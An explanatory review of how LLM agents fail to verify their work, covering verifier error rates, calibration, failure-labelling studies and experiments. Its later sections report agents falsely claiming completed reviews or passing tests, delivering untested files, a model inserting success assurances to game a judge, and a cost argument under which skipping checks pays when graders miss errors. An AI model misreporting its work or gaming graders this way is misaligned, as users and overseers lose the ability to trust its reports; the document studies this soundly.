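# Verification failures in LLM agents: omitted checks, underspecified checks and overconfident verifiers

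## What does it mean for an agent to check its work, and in what ways can that fail?

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Agents make mistakes in tasks such as repairing software, reconciling accounts and looking up references, so their finished work needs verification, which means deciding whether it is right. The agent may verify its own work, or a test program, a second model or a person may do it. When verification fails, wrong work is accepted or correct work is rejected, and a user who sees only "task complete" cannot tell whether the verdict was sound.

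*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run as a series of actions and observations, in which the agent issues commands and the environment returns a result after each one. The full record of the run is the trajectory. The final output is either correct or incorrect, and a verifier scores the trajectory without knowing which. Anthropic also calls a trajectory a "transcript", and it calls the scoring logic a "grader", which may contain several assertions or checks. A check is a single test of whether the work meets one stated criterion. The verifier is whatever runs the checks and accepts or rejects the work.

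### One task and three failures

Suppose a company's customer list contains duplicates. The function that should remove them compares e-mail addresses character by character, so an address typed once with a capital letter and once without counts as two customers. An agent is told to make the function return each customer once, keeping the most recent record. It opens the file, makes the comparison ignore capitalization, and reports that the bug is fixed. The edit merges the duplicates, but it keeps the first record for each customer. The list runs from oldest to newest, so every merged customer ends up with an out-of-date postal address.

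An error in an edited function can get past verification if the agent never runs the function. The trajectory then contains an edit and a claim of success, with nothing between them. This is an omitted check, meaning one that the task called for but the agent didn't make.

An underspecified check tests less than the task requires, or tests something else. Suppose an agent repairs a function that should return a list of customers, then runs it on sample data and checks only that it returns a list. The broken function would have passed the same test, so passing it is almost no evidence that the repair worked. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a real case from ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company. ChatDev produced a chess program that compiled and went through review phases, but the program had runtime bugs, and no one had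 tested it against the rules of chess. A check that tests the wrong thing can also reject good work. For example, a test that requires the customers in alphabetical order would fail a perfect repair if the task never mentioned that order. Anthropic mentions an agent that "failed" an evaluation as written although its solution served the user better.

In the remaining case, the agent hands its edit to an LLM judge (a language model prompted to act as verifier), which approves the edit with 95% confidence. The judge receives the edit and the agent's summary but not the customer list, so it has no evidence that the oldest record comes first. A verifier is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds the rate at which it is right, which can easily happen when evidence is missing. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) points out that a trajectory may lack evidence of the final state of the files or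 database, and a verifier that reads only the trajectory then judges only what the agent recorded. Running tests and inspecting files provide evidence beyond the agent's own account, but they do not guarantee correctness.

Cemri and colleagues classified failures in multi-agent systems by studying their trajectories. They divide verification failures into premature termination, "no or incomplete verification" and "incorrect verification". The second category covers both a function that nobody ran and a test that only checked for a list. Separating these two cases is useful in practice because an omitted check needs to be run, whereas rerunning the list test would change nothing. Their definitions do not include confidence, which needs separate treatment because a user often has little else to judge the work by.

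### How often accepted work is correct

A verifier can accept wrong work (a false acceptance) or reject correct work (a false rejection). Much of the literature uses "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but authors disagree about what counts as positive. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier accepted. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that look for invented citations, it is a genuine citation that the verifier flagged, which is a false rejection. Sadhuka and colleagues call a false rejection a "false alarm".

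Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at tasks like the duplicate remover and 300 of them are correct before anyone checks. The base rate *b* is then 0.30. Suppose also that the verifier accepts 95% of correct work (*s* = 0.95) and 40% of wrong work (*f* = 0.40, the false acceptance rate). Of the 300 correct attempts it accepts 285. Of the 700 wrong ones it accepts 280. A user who receives an accepted attempt is holding one of 565, of which 285 are correct, which is about 50%. In general:

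$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}$$

This is Bayes' rule, which appears in several notations in work on agents and reasoning models. *MatryoshkaThinking* (2025) uses it to predict a model's accuracy after a round of verification. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a form that is easier to calculate mentally, in which acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by *s*/*f*. Here, multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 by 0.95/0.40, or roughly 2.4, gives about even odds.

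Lowering *f* to 0.10 cuts the number of wrong attempts the verifier accepts from 280 to 70, so about 80% of accepted work is correct. Raising *s* helps far less. If the verifier accepted every correct attempt but *f* stayed at 0.40, the share of accepted work that is correct would rise from 50% to only 52%. False rejections still waste correct work. With *s* = 0.50 and *f* = 0.05, 81% of accepted work is correct, but the verifier discards half of the correct attempts. Such waste is common among machine-written verifiers. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that all 19 models it tested were worse at accepting valid work than at rejecting invalid work.

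The base rate matters as much as the verifier does. With *s* fixed at 0.95, the share of accepted work that is correct comes out as follows:

| Base rate | *f* = 0.40 | *f* = 0.10 | *f* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
| 30% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 60% | 78% | 93% | 99% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | over 99% |

A verifier with the same error rates is nearly useless in one corner of the table and hardly necessary in another. *HALLMARK* shows the same effect in the opposite case, where errors are rare. If 2% of citations are invented, only one in ten to one in six flags is correct, even for the most precise verifiers in its comparison. For open-weight models that flag too freely, the figure is one in 39 to one in 35.

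A published false-acceptance rate may not equal *f*, because *f* is a share of the wrong answers only and the published rate may be a share of all answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that an LLM judge wrongly accepted 168 of 500 answers to mathematics problems, a rate of 33.6%, but those 500 include correct answers. The judge also rejected 81 correct answers, so at most 419 were wrong, and *f* was at least 40%. The paper's examples show that such errors occur in ordinary cases. The judge accepted a garbled answer to a simple alternating sum, and a rule-based checker rejected 0.028672 because it did not match the expected fraction, 448/15625, which is the same number.

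### The three failures in the formula

Omitting a check means accepting every attempt. Both *s* and *f* equal 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the share of accepted work that is correct stays at the base rate of 30%. Aksu points out that any verifier with *s* equal to *f* leaves this share unchanged, however much work it appears to do. A reviewer who tossed a coin would also leave it at 30%, and would reject half of the correct attempts.

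When a check is underspecified, *f* averages over kinds of error that the check catches at different rates. Suppose that of the 700 wrong attempts, 200 crash, 400 return a list that still contains duplicates, and 100 merge the duplicates but keep the record with the outdated address. A test that checks only whether the output is a list catches all the crashes and none of the other errors. It accepts 500 of the 700 wrong attempts, so *f* is 0.71 overall, but 0 for crashes and 1 for the other errors. If the test also accepts all 300 correct attempts, 37.5% of accepted attempts are correct. Adding a test for remaining duplicates catches 400 more wrong attempts and raises that share to 75%. The wrong attempts that are still accepted all have the outdated address. *f* can also change while the test stays the same. If the agent learned never to crash but still left duplicates in, *f* for the list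 test would rise to 1.

The overconfident reviewer reports 95% confidence in the work it approves. If *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.40, the formula gives a 50% chance that this work is correct, and even at *f* = 0.10 it gives 80%. The reported 95% would be accurate if *f* were about 0.02, or if *f* stayed at 0.40 and the agents were right 89% of the time before review. It is easy to mistake *s* for the chance that approved work is correct, but *s* is the share of correct work that the reviewer approves. In the example, the share of approved work that is correct is 45 points lower.

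### Retries, repeated checks and long tasks

Agents often respond to a rejection by trying again until something passes. Under the formula's assumptions, this produces more accepted solutions, but the same share of them are correct. Lu and colleagues define "verifier gain" as that share minus the solver's own accuracy (a gain of 20 points in the running example). They show that with unlimited resampling, the improvement in accuracy converges to this gain. In their tests of 144 solver-verifier pairings, this prediction matched the measured improvement much better with up to ten attempts than with up to three.

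Further checks can help if their errors are independent. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a candidate must pass several checks whose errors are independent given whether the candidate is correct, each extra check multiplies the odds by *s*/*f* again. A second independent reviewer with *f* = 0.40 would raise the example from 50% to about 71%. But two reviewers who both lack the customer list will both miss the outdated address, and a second test for a list only repeats the first. If the second check errs on exactly the same cases as the first, the figure stays at 50%.

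The formula is exact when *s* and *f* are both measured on the agent and kind of task at hand. Using rates from another agent assumes that the new agent's mistakes are just as easy for the verifier to spot, but Lu and colleagues found that verification helps less when the solutions come from models similar to the verifier.

Zhao and colleagues find that errors compound when a task consists of dependent steps and a verifier passes each one before the next begins, so longer chains are less likely to be correct. If accepted work has an 80% chance of being correct at each of five steps, the whole chain is correct about a third of the time.

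### Calibration and discrimination

Many verifiers return a probability instead of a plain yes or no. Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good these probabilities are. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) calls a predictor calibrated if a fraction *p* of the predictions it makes with confidence *p* are correct. Discrimination is the ability to score correct work above wrong work.

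A verifier that gives every repaired function a 30% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 attempts, because 300 are correct, but its scores can't help the user tell which ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the same example with a constant score of 0.6 and concludes that such a score has "zero discriminative power". To act on a score, the user has to pick a cut-off, and with a constant score every cut-off accepts either all of the work or none of it. If the user accepts all of it, 30% of the accepted work is correct, the same as if the check had been omitted.

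A reviewer could give every correct repair a 99% chance of being right and every wrong one a 95% chance. These numbers are terrible as probabilities, but they sort the repairs perfectly, since a cut-off at 97% accepts all of the correct ones and none of the wrong. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) illustrates this with one right and one wrong answer, and calls the accuracy of the probabilities and the ability to sort answers logically independent.

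Overconfidence is a fault of calibration, whereas a test that only looks for a list has a fault of discrimination, because it passes both the outdated address and the correct repair. Which fault matters more depends on how the user uses the score. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies a policy that accepts work with a high score from a lightweight verifier, rejects work with a low score and sends the rest to a stronger, more resource-intensive check. If the verifier is calibrated, the policy can treat a score as the probability that the work is correct. But calibration does not ensure that many scores fall near either end, and the verifier that always answers 30% would make the policy treat every attempt the same way. Sadhuka and colleagues note that calibration alone also does not limit how much successful work a cut-off will reject. Finally, a verifier is calibrated only for a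 particular population of work. If the verifier that always answers 30% were used with an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, its estimate would be half the true rate.

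## How many agent failures come down to verification?

In two studies of LLM agent trajectories, verification failures made up about a quarter of the failures that annotators found in older multi-agent systems and about half of the failures of four strong models from early 2026. Neither figure measures the share of failed tasks that a better check would have saved, which someone deciding whether to invest in verification needs to know.

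### A quarter of the labels in older systems

Cemri and colleagues built their taxonomy, MAST, by reading trajectories before deciding what to look for. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours on 150 runs from five multi-agent frameworks, noting what went wrong until further runs produced no new kinds of failure. The third version of their paper lists 14 failure modes in three categories: system design (such as repeating finished steps), inter-agent misalignment (such as one agent withholding information that another needs), and task verification.

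They then extended the labels to 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, on programming, mathematics and general-assistant tasks. That was too much to read by hand, so OpenAI's o1 model did most of the labelling, with the definitions and some worked examples in its prompt. To find out whether different annotators would apply the definitions in the same way, Cemri and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

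$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The human experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. Three of them labelled five runs at a time, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. The 0.88 comes from the final rounds of this process, so newcomers might agree less. The o1 annotator reached a kappa of 0.77 against the experts, with 94% raw agreement, which implies a chance agreement of about 74%. Chance agreement is high because most failure modes are absent from most runs, so two annotators who usually answer "no" will often agree even if they read carelessly. The o1 annotator found 77% of the failures the experts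 had marked, and the experts had also marked 83% of the failures it reported.

Premature termination accounts for 6.2% of all labels, no or incomplete verification for 8.2% and incorrect verification for 9.1%, for a verification total of 23.5%. These are not shares of runs, because all 14 percentages add up to 100 although a single run can have several labels. The counts for 400 runs with open-weight models confirm this. In those runs, o1 marked "no or incomplete verification" 189 times, which is equivalent to 11.5% of all 1,642 runs and already exceeds 8.2%. The 189 labels correspond to 47% of the 400 runs but only 10% of the labels on them, because each run had nearly five labels on average.

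The models are old by now, and the newest dates from early 2025. They include GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama. CodeLlama produced half of the 400 open-weight runs, and its runs received 73% of the labels given to that group.

Many of the verifiers in these systems made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, even when their prompts asked for thorough verification. The paper's main example is ChatDev's chess program. MetaGPT, another framework that imitates a software company, also wrote a chess program, and its tests checked that the program accepted legal moves by a knight, a bishop and a rook. A program that accepted every move would also pass. Cemri and colleagues classify ChatDev's program under "no or incomplete verification" and MetaGPT's under "incorrect verification", so the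 two modes are hard to tell apart.

### Half of the failures in newer agents

*CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao and colleagues, 2026) mainly describes a way to generate training tasks for command-line agents, but it also reports a study of why such agents fail. The researchers ran each model twice on every task in Terminal-Bench 2, which covers areas such as software engineering, system administration and data processing. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then used GPT-5.4 to read each failed run and choose the one failure mode "most causally responsible" from a list of nine. Three of the nine concern verification: premature termination, no or incorrect verification, and weak verification.

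Verification errors were the largest class of failure for all four strong models, at 47% to 60% of failures. Weak verification accounted for 36% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, and absent or incorrect verification for 20%. For GPT-5.3-Codex, weak verification accounted for only 10%, and absent or incorrect verification for 47%. GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro resembled GPT-5.3-Codex, though they made more errors in carrying out the task itself.

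Hua and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex tends to skip the check altogether. That may be true, but the label alone can't establish it, because it also covers agents that ran the wrong check.

The study also includes a weaker, 32-billion-parameter model that Hua and colleagues trained on their own tasks. Verification accounted for only 27% of its failures. It more often got stuck earlier, and repeated steps alone accounted for 23%. The lower share for verification doesn't mean that the model checked its work better. It solved about a third of Terminal-Bench 2, so verification failures affected roughly 18% of all its runs. A stronger model that failed on 35% of its runs, half of them because of verification, would have nearly the same rate, 17.5%, even though verification's share of its failures would be almost twice as large.

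### Why the two studies do not form a trend

The two studies differ in too many ways for the rise from 23.5% to around half to show that verification is getting worse, or that it becomes the main obstacle as models get better at everything else. The second idea is plausible, though, and the comparison with the weaker model fits it.

Cemri and colleagues studied teams of agents writing small games, solving mathematics problems and answering general questions, while Hua and colleagues studied agents working in a terminal. Either the difference in tasks or the difference in systems could change the figures substantially. When Cemri and colleagues kept the framework and the model fixed and changed only the benchmark, verification labels rose from 0.37 per run on grade-school mathematics to 0.67 on Olympiad problems. With the model and tasks fixed, MetaGPT had 1.56 times as many verification failures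 as ChatDev, which has separate phases for testing and review. MetaGPT also had at least 60% fewer failures in the other two categories, which further raises verification's share of its failures.

The labelling rules would produce different figures even for the same runs. Suppose that in each of ten failed runs the agent misread the instructions, repeated a step and then omitted a check. Under MAST each run gets three labels, so verification accounts for one third of the labels. If the annotator must choose a single cause for each run, verification's share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on which errors the annotator considers decisive.

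The two studies also define their categories differently. MAST groups absent checks with incomplete ones, while Hua and colleagues group them with incorrect ones and label weak checks separately. As a result, neither study reports how often checks are omitted, and this frequency can't be calculated from the published figures.

### Did the missing check cause the failure?

When an agent delivers a wrong result and claims success, this can almost always be counted as a verification failure, because an adequate check would have caught the error. An annotator who has to name one cause must therefore choose between the original mistake and the failure to catch it, and the trajectory doesn't determine which is correct.

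Two of the examples that Cemri and colleagues give for "no or incomplete verification" differ in the kind of check that would have caught the error. In one, a character buys an aquarium, rocks, coral, 20 fish and some fish food, and the problem gives no price for the fish. The agent took the 20 to be dollars and answered $43. Redoing the sum would have given the same answer, and only rereading the problem would have exposed the mistake. In the other, an agent had to find a forgotten quiz score that brings the average of nine quizzes to 70. It counted ten quizzes and answered 130. With 130 included, the nine scores average about 78, so one line of arithmetic would have exposed the mistake.

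A missing check explains a failure only if the check would have found the error and the agent could then have fixed it. Suppose 100 failed runs contain no check. If a reasonable check would have found the error in 60 of them, and the agent could have fixed half of those errors, adding the check would have prevented 30 of the 100 failures.

Agents also omit checks in runs that succeed. Cemri and colleagues had the annotator label runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT without knowing which had succeeded. The percentages they report fit 30 runs of each system:

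| Label | System | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No or incomplete verification | ChatDev | 1 of 10 | 2 of 20 |
| No or incomplete verification | MetaGPT | 2 of 12 | 1 of 18 |
| Incorrect verification | ChatDev | 2 of 10 | 5 of 20 |
| Incorrect verification | MetaGPT | 2 of 12 | 5 of 18 |

Across the two systems, the annotator found no or incomplete verification in 14% of successful runs and 8% of failed ones, and incorrect verification in 18% of successful runs and 26% of failed ones. These differences amount to a few runs and may be chance, but they give no reason to think that a label of "no or incomplete verification" identifies the cause of a failure. An agent can get the answer right without checking it, and Cemri and colleagues call these flaws non-fatal.

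The labels are also less certain than a kappa of 0.77 suggests. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) had eight models label 393 of the MAST runs for 13 failure modes. Answering "no" every time would have matched 69.5% of the existing labels, and all eight models matched fewer. This doesn't prove that the eight models were wrong, because the comparison is mostly between language models. All 393 runs come from AG2, a framework for which people labelled failures in at most 30 runs. But a share such as 8.2% could be quite different if another model had done the labelling.

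The single-cause labels in *CLI-Universe* are even harder to assign. The annotator, GPT-5.4, had to decide whether an adequate check was missing and whether its absence decided the outcome. The second judgment depends on what would have happened if the agent had checked adequately, which even a careful reading of the actual run cannot show.

### Changing the verification and measuring success

Researchers can test whether poor verification causes failures by changing how a system checks its work and seeing whether it completes more tasks. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev, which originally went through design, coding and testing once. They made it repeat these steps until the agent playing chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or until it reached a limit. Success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25% to 40.6%.

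That gain of 15.6 points amounts to five tasks. Cemri and colleagues attribute it to an added check of the program against the task's overall objective, but the loop also gave the agents more chances to revise their code, and the trial doesn't show how much each change contributed. On HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, the same change raised ChatDev's already high success rate only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

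Their other trial used a pair of agents to solve 200 grade-school mathematics problems. A rewritten prompt, with a section requiring the agent to verify its solution step by step, raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Here too, the trial changed more than verification, because the new prompt added an instruction on what to answer when a problem lacks necessary data, as the fish problem does. Some of the five-point gain may come from that instruction.

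Cemri and colleagues also replaced the pair with three agents, including a dedicated verifier that alone could end the conversation. With GPT-4, this version scored 85.5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the original's score. With GPT-4o, it scored 88.83%, against 84.25% for the original. So adding a verifier may or may not help, even on the same problems, and we can't predict which from a system's failure labels.

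### Repairing one step and running the task again

A more precise experiment would repair a single step in a failed run. An experimenter could return to the point just before the agent reported success, insert the missing check and let the agent continue, then use tests hidden from the agent to determine whether the final result is correct. The experimenter would also need to rerun the same cases without the check, because agents vary between attempts and some would succeed on a second try anyway.

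Suppose that 15 of 100 failed runs succeed when rerun unchanged, and 45 succeed when rerun with the check added, so the check rescues 30 runs. Repairing the original mistake instead might make 95 succeed, which would rescue 80. The two effects add up to 110, more than the number of failures, because either repair would rescue some of the same runs. An annotator who assigns one cause to each failure cannot record this overlap.

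Hou and colleagues carry out part of such an experiment. Their aim is to learn which kinds of error lead to which others, so that a model looking for errors in a trajectory knows what else to look for. They start with pairs in which error A tends to come before error B, and in which B is more common when A is present. GPT-4o then rewrites the step where A first occurs, and an LLM judge confirms that A is gone. The rest of the run continues from the repaired step, with the outputs of all tools held at their original values. Another call to the judge decides whether B still occurs. They measure the effect as

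$$\Delta(A \to B) = \text{mean}\left[X_B - X_B^{\text{cf}}\right]$$

where *X*<sub>B</sub> is 1 if B occurs in the original run and 0 if it doesn't, and *X*<sub>B</sub><sup>cf</sup> is the same for the repaired run. The method uses only runs in which B originally followed A, so the effect is simply the share of repaired runs from which B disappears. Hou and colleagues accept a link between A and B if that share exceeds 15%.

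They applied the method to two collections of trajectories. TRAIL's annotations mark the exact step of each error, so they could rerun the agent, and 12 of 13 candidate links passed. The MAST runs were recorded conversations that they could not restart, so GPT-4o wrote a plausible continuation instead. In about 70% of those trials the judge could not assess what had happened to the later error, and 11 of 23 links passed.

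In one of the accepted MAST links, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions leads to premature termination, which both studies count as a verification failure. If repairing an earlier fault prevents premature termination, at least some of the verification failures they count are symptoms of that fault. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from simulated continuations.

The method has other limits as a test of verification. It measures whether a later error disappears, but not whether the agent then completes the task. It compares the repaired run with the original rather than with an unrepaired rerun, so an error that would have disappeared by chance counts in favour of the repair. Holding tool outputs fixed is a particular problem for missing checks. Under the repair instructions for weak verification, GPT-4o must add a thorough check against the task's requirements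 and must not invent the result. But if the check requires running a new test, the original tool outputs can't contain the test's result. Hou and colleagues leave evaluating actual repairs to future work because it would require rerunning multi-agent systems at scale.

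## Why do agents skip checks, or report checks they did not make?

An agent can omit a check in four ways, which need different remedies. The agent that edits the duplicate remover may stop after the edit without running the function. It may skip the run and also tell the user that the tests pass. It may hand the edit to a second agent, which assumes that the first one tested it. Or it may run the function, notice an outdated address and deliver the work anyway. In this last case the agent has technically made the check, but the user gets the same wrong customer list as without it.

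### Trusting another agent, and ignoring a problem

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organizations, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent had its own documents and tools and could reach the others only by message. Four of the 20 failure modes in their taxonomy concern verification:

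- **V1, no re-check.** The agent never goes back to a source to test another agent's claim. In one run, the only agent with internet access wrongly reported that it had none, and the team failed to find a football result that it could have looked up.
- **V2, filing on unchecked corroboration.** The agent treats a report of evidence as the evidence. One coordinator filed an answer citing "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four. The answer was right, but the coordinator had not checked it.
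- **V3, detection without consequence.** An escrow agent, which holds a buyer's payment until delivery, saw that buyer and seller had given different tracking numbers. It withheld the money from the seller, but it also refused the buyer a refund because the seller said the parcel's postal code matched the order. The seller's own filed record listed a different code.
- **V4, undrawn conclusion.** The agent has all the facts that reveal a problem and never puts them together. In contract negotiations, agents recorded that a counteroffer had no support and didn't infer that the other side might be deceiving them.

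Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent in the collection that re-fetched a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes redid calculations. Analysis agents did much of the tagging, so people may have missed exceptions. The researchers claim only to show which failures occur, not how often.

In a chain of agents, each one can assume that an earlier agent got the facts right. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer approves the result. The reviewer never sees the filings, so it can check only whether the report is internally consistent. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the first step. GPT-4o, which also had no access to the filings, flagged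 72.0% of the wrong figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the reviewer's, because by then the analyst and writer had turned the figures into growth rates and confident prose.

In a further experiment, 60.7% of the wrong figures survived to the end when there were no checks. A program that compared figures with reference values after the last step left 58.4%, and the same program run after every handoff left 16.2%. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But their comparison varied more than timing, because the program at the end could only flag errors, while the programs between agents also passed on corrections. A similar program in their first experiment still detected 67.1% of the wrong figures in the reviewer's output. A final check that could send the report back might therefore leave far fewer than 58.4% of the wrong figures.

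A pipeline of agents is not always worse than other arrangements. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) predicted that early errors would cascade through a pipeline. They then used one model to forecast 100 prediction markets in five arrangements. The pipeline had the lowest forecasting error, but no difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant in paired t-tests.

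### How often do agents report work they did not do?

Developers now look for false reports in their own models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, the documents in which a developer describes its tests of a model. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it saw in coding.

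Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of proofs, and to say how they had scoped the review. The check was reading the files, and the transcript shows whether agents did it. The researchers counted a file as read if a single line unique to it reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs with 12 models.

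An LLM judge then compared the reports from those incomplete runs with the list of unread files. It found that 52.8% of the reports explicitly claimed a complete review, 27.5% didn't mention the unread files and 19.6% disclosed them. The share of misleading reports (the first two groups combined) ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Runs that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that more checking was needed. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers chose large sets of files after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

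In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared each report with the record of what the agent had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

They also classified 339 such claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Only 6.2% misreported the outcome of a check, while 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes after real checks had passed. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. The true share of invented test results may be higher than 6.2%, because users can object only to what they notice, and a program that still crashes is easier to notice than a test that nobody ran.

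An agent can also change its work after checking it. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build or improve other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. *AgentSWE* lists nine final reports that the record contradicts, and in all nine the agent claimed to have completed the work. The record contradicts none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial work or failure, so these admissions deserve more trust than claims of completion.

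Some published rates look higher because they are calculated only over failed attempts. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents claimed success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps that a program grades by inspecting the database. The figure covers only agents designed to signal completion explicitly, and it doesn't measure what share of all their success claims were false.

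Other studies found few skipped tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable commands. The study still confirmed 13 overclaims across its agents. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and software on small repositories with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and two did so twice. Agents seem to run a check reliably when it is one obvious command, and much less reliably when it means opening dozens of files.

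An agent may also run tests without including them in its submission for others to rerun. *VeeReview* (2026) found that the share of submitted code changes that included tests ranged from 22.0% to 45.8% across five agents. The agents mostly worked in different repositories, so these figures can't be used to rank them, and a change without new tests may have passed existing ones.

### When skipping a check looks sensible

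Suppose a check costs 1, an undetected error costs 10, and the check catches 80% of errors. If *p* is the probability of an error, the check prevents an expected loss of

$$p \times 0.8 \times 10 = 8p$$

The check is worth 2.4 when the error probability is 0.30, well above the 1 needed to justify it. An agent that believes the probability is 0.05 would value the same check at 0.4 and skip it. Checking and skipping are equally good at a probability of 0.125.

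Over 100 tasks with 30 errors, skipping every check leads to a loss of 300, or 10 per error. Checking every task reduces the loss to 160, with 100 from the checks and 60 from the six errors they miss. The overconfident agent expects only five errors, so it predicts a loss of 50 without checks and 110 with them. It skips the checks because it expects to lose 60 less, but it actually loses 140 more than if it had checked.

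Training can produce behavior that fits this calculation even if the agent never does the calculation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports more false success on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after little exploration, as we would expect if they thought errors were unlikely. But Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that cheating is concentrated in its hardest tasks. This also fits the calculation, since honest work and thorough checks take more effort on hard tasks. Because the explanation fits both patterns, it needs a more direct test, such as varying the effort a check takes while keeping the task the same.

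The calculation also depends on whose loss is counted. Errors take up users' time, and Yang and colleagues found that resolving a disputed claim took 4.3 further user messages on average and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. But a model in training is penalized only for errors its grader catches. If the grader catches one in five of the errors left in the work, the model's expected loss per error is 2 instead of 10, and the check is worth 0.48 even at an error probability of 0.30. A model that judges its own work perfectly would then still do better by skipping the check.

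### Evidence for the proposed causes

**Training rewards the final output.** If a grader sees only the final report, it may reward a convincing but false claim of completion and penalize an honest admission that the work is incomplete. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation but did not test it. They also suggest that training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they claimed to have done, so training never taught them the difference between doing the work and claiming to have done it.

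The best evidence for the first explanation comes from model developers. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe a model that Qwen's developers trained to simulate an agent's environment. The model learned to insert assurances of success into its output, which raised its scores from an LLM judge without making its predictions more accurate.

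OpenAI responded to o3's behavior by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. But all of those reviews were possible to complete, so the models could have learned to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that they stopped early.

**The agent decides when it is done**, so it can finish without making a check if nothing in the system requires one. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman) tests whether agents miss problems because they can't see them or because nothing prompts them to look. Its benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, gives agents raw data with hidden hazards, such as a stock index's company list with many names packed into one field. An agent that reads only the first name in each row produces a normal-looking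 table that follows one company instead of the index. The benchmark scores whether the data is correct separately from whether the agent warned about the hazards.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about 74% of the applicable warnings by default and 90% when instructed to plan for hazards, do the work, verify it and resolve problems. Its average task score rose by roughly a quarter. Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute the gain mainly to the planning stage and to more reliable submission of answers, and only about 6% of it to retries after self-criticism. The model could evidently identify many hazards that it had not been mentioning. However, keyword matching determined whether a warning counted, so the higher rate doesn't show that the agent handled each hazard correctly.

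**Agents lose track of requirements in long contexts.** *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that when an agent has more dependencies to track than its context can hold, it assumes the rest are satisfied. The paper states this as a premise and does not measure it. A full context window cannot explain the unread files in Smyth and colleagues' study, because every set of files fitted within every model's limit. A model may still lose track of an instruction well within its context limit. Long inputs can also use up an agent's steps. On one DiscRun-Bench task, extra documentation pushed Claude Sonnet 4.6 past its step limit, and it failed a task it had otherwise completed.

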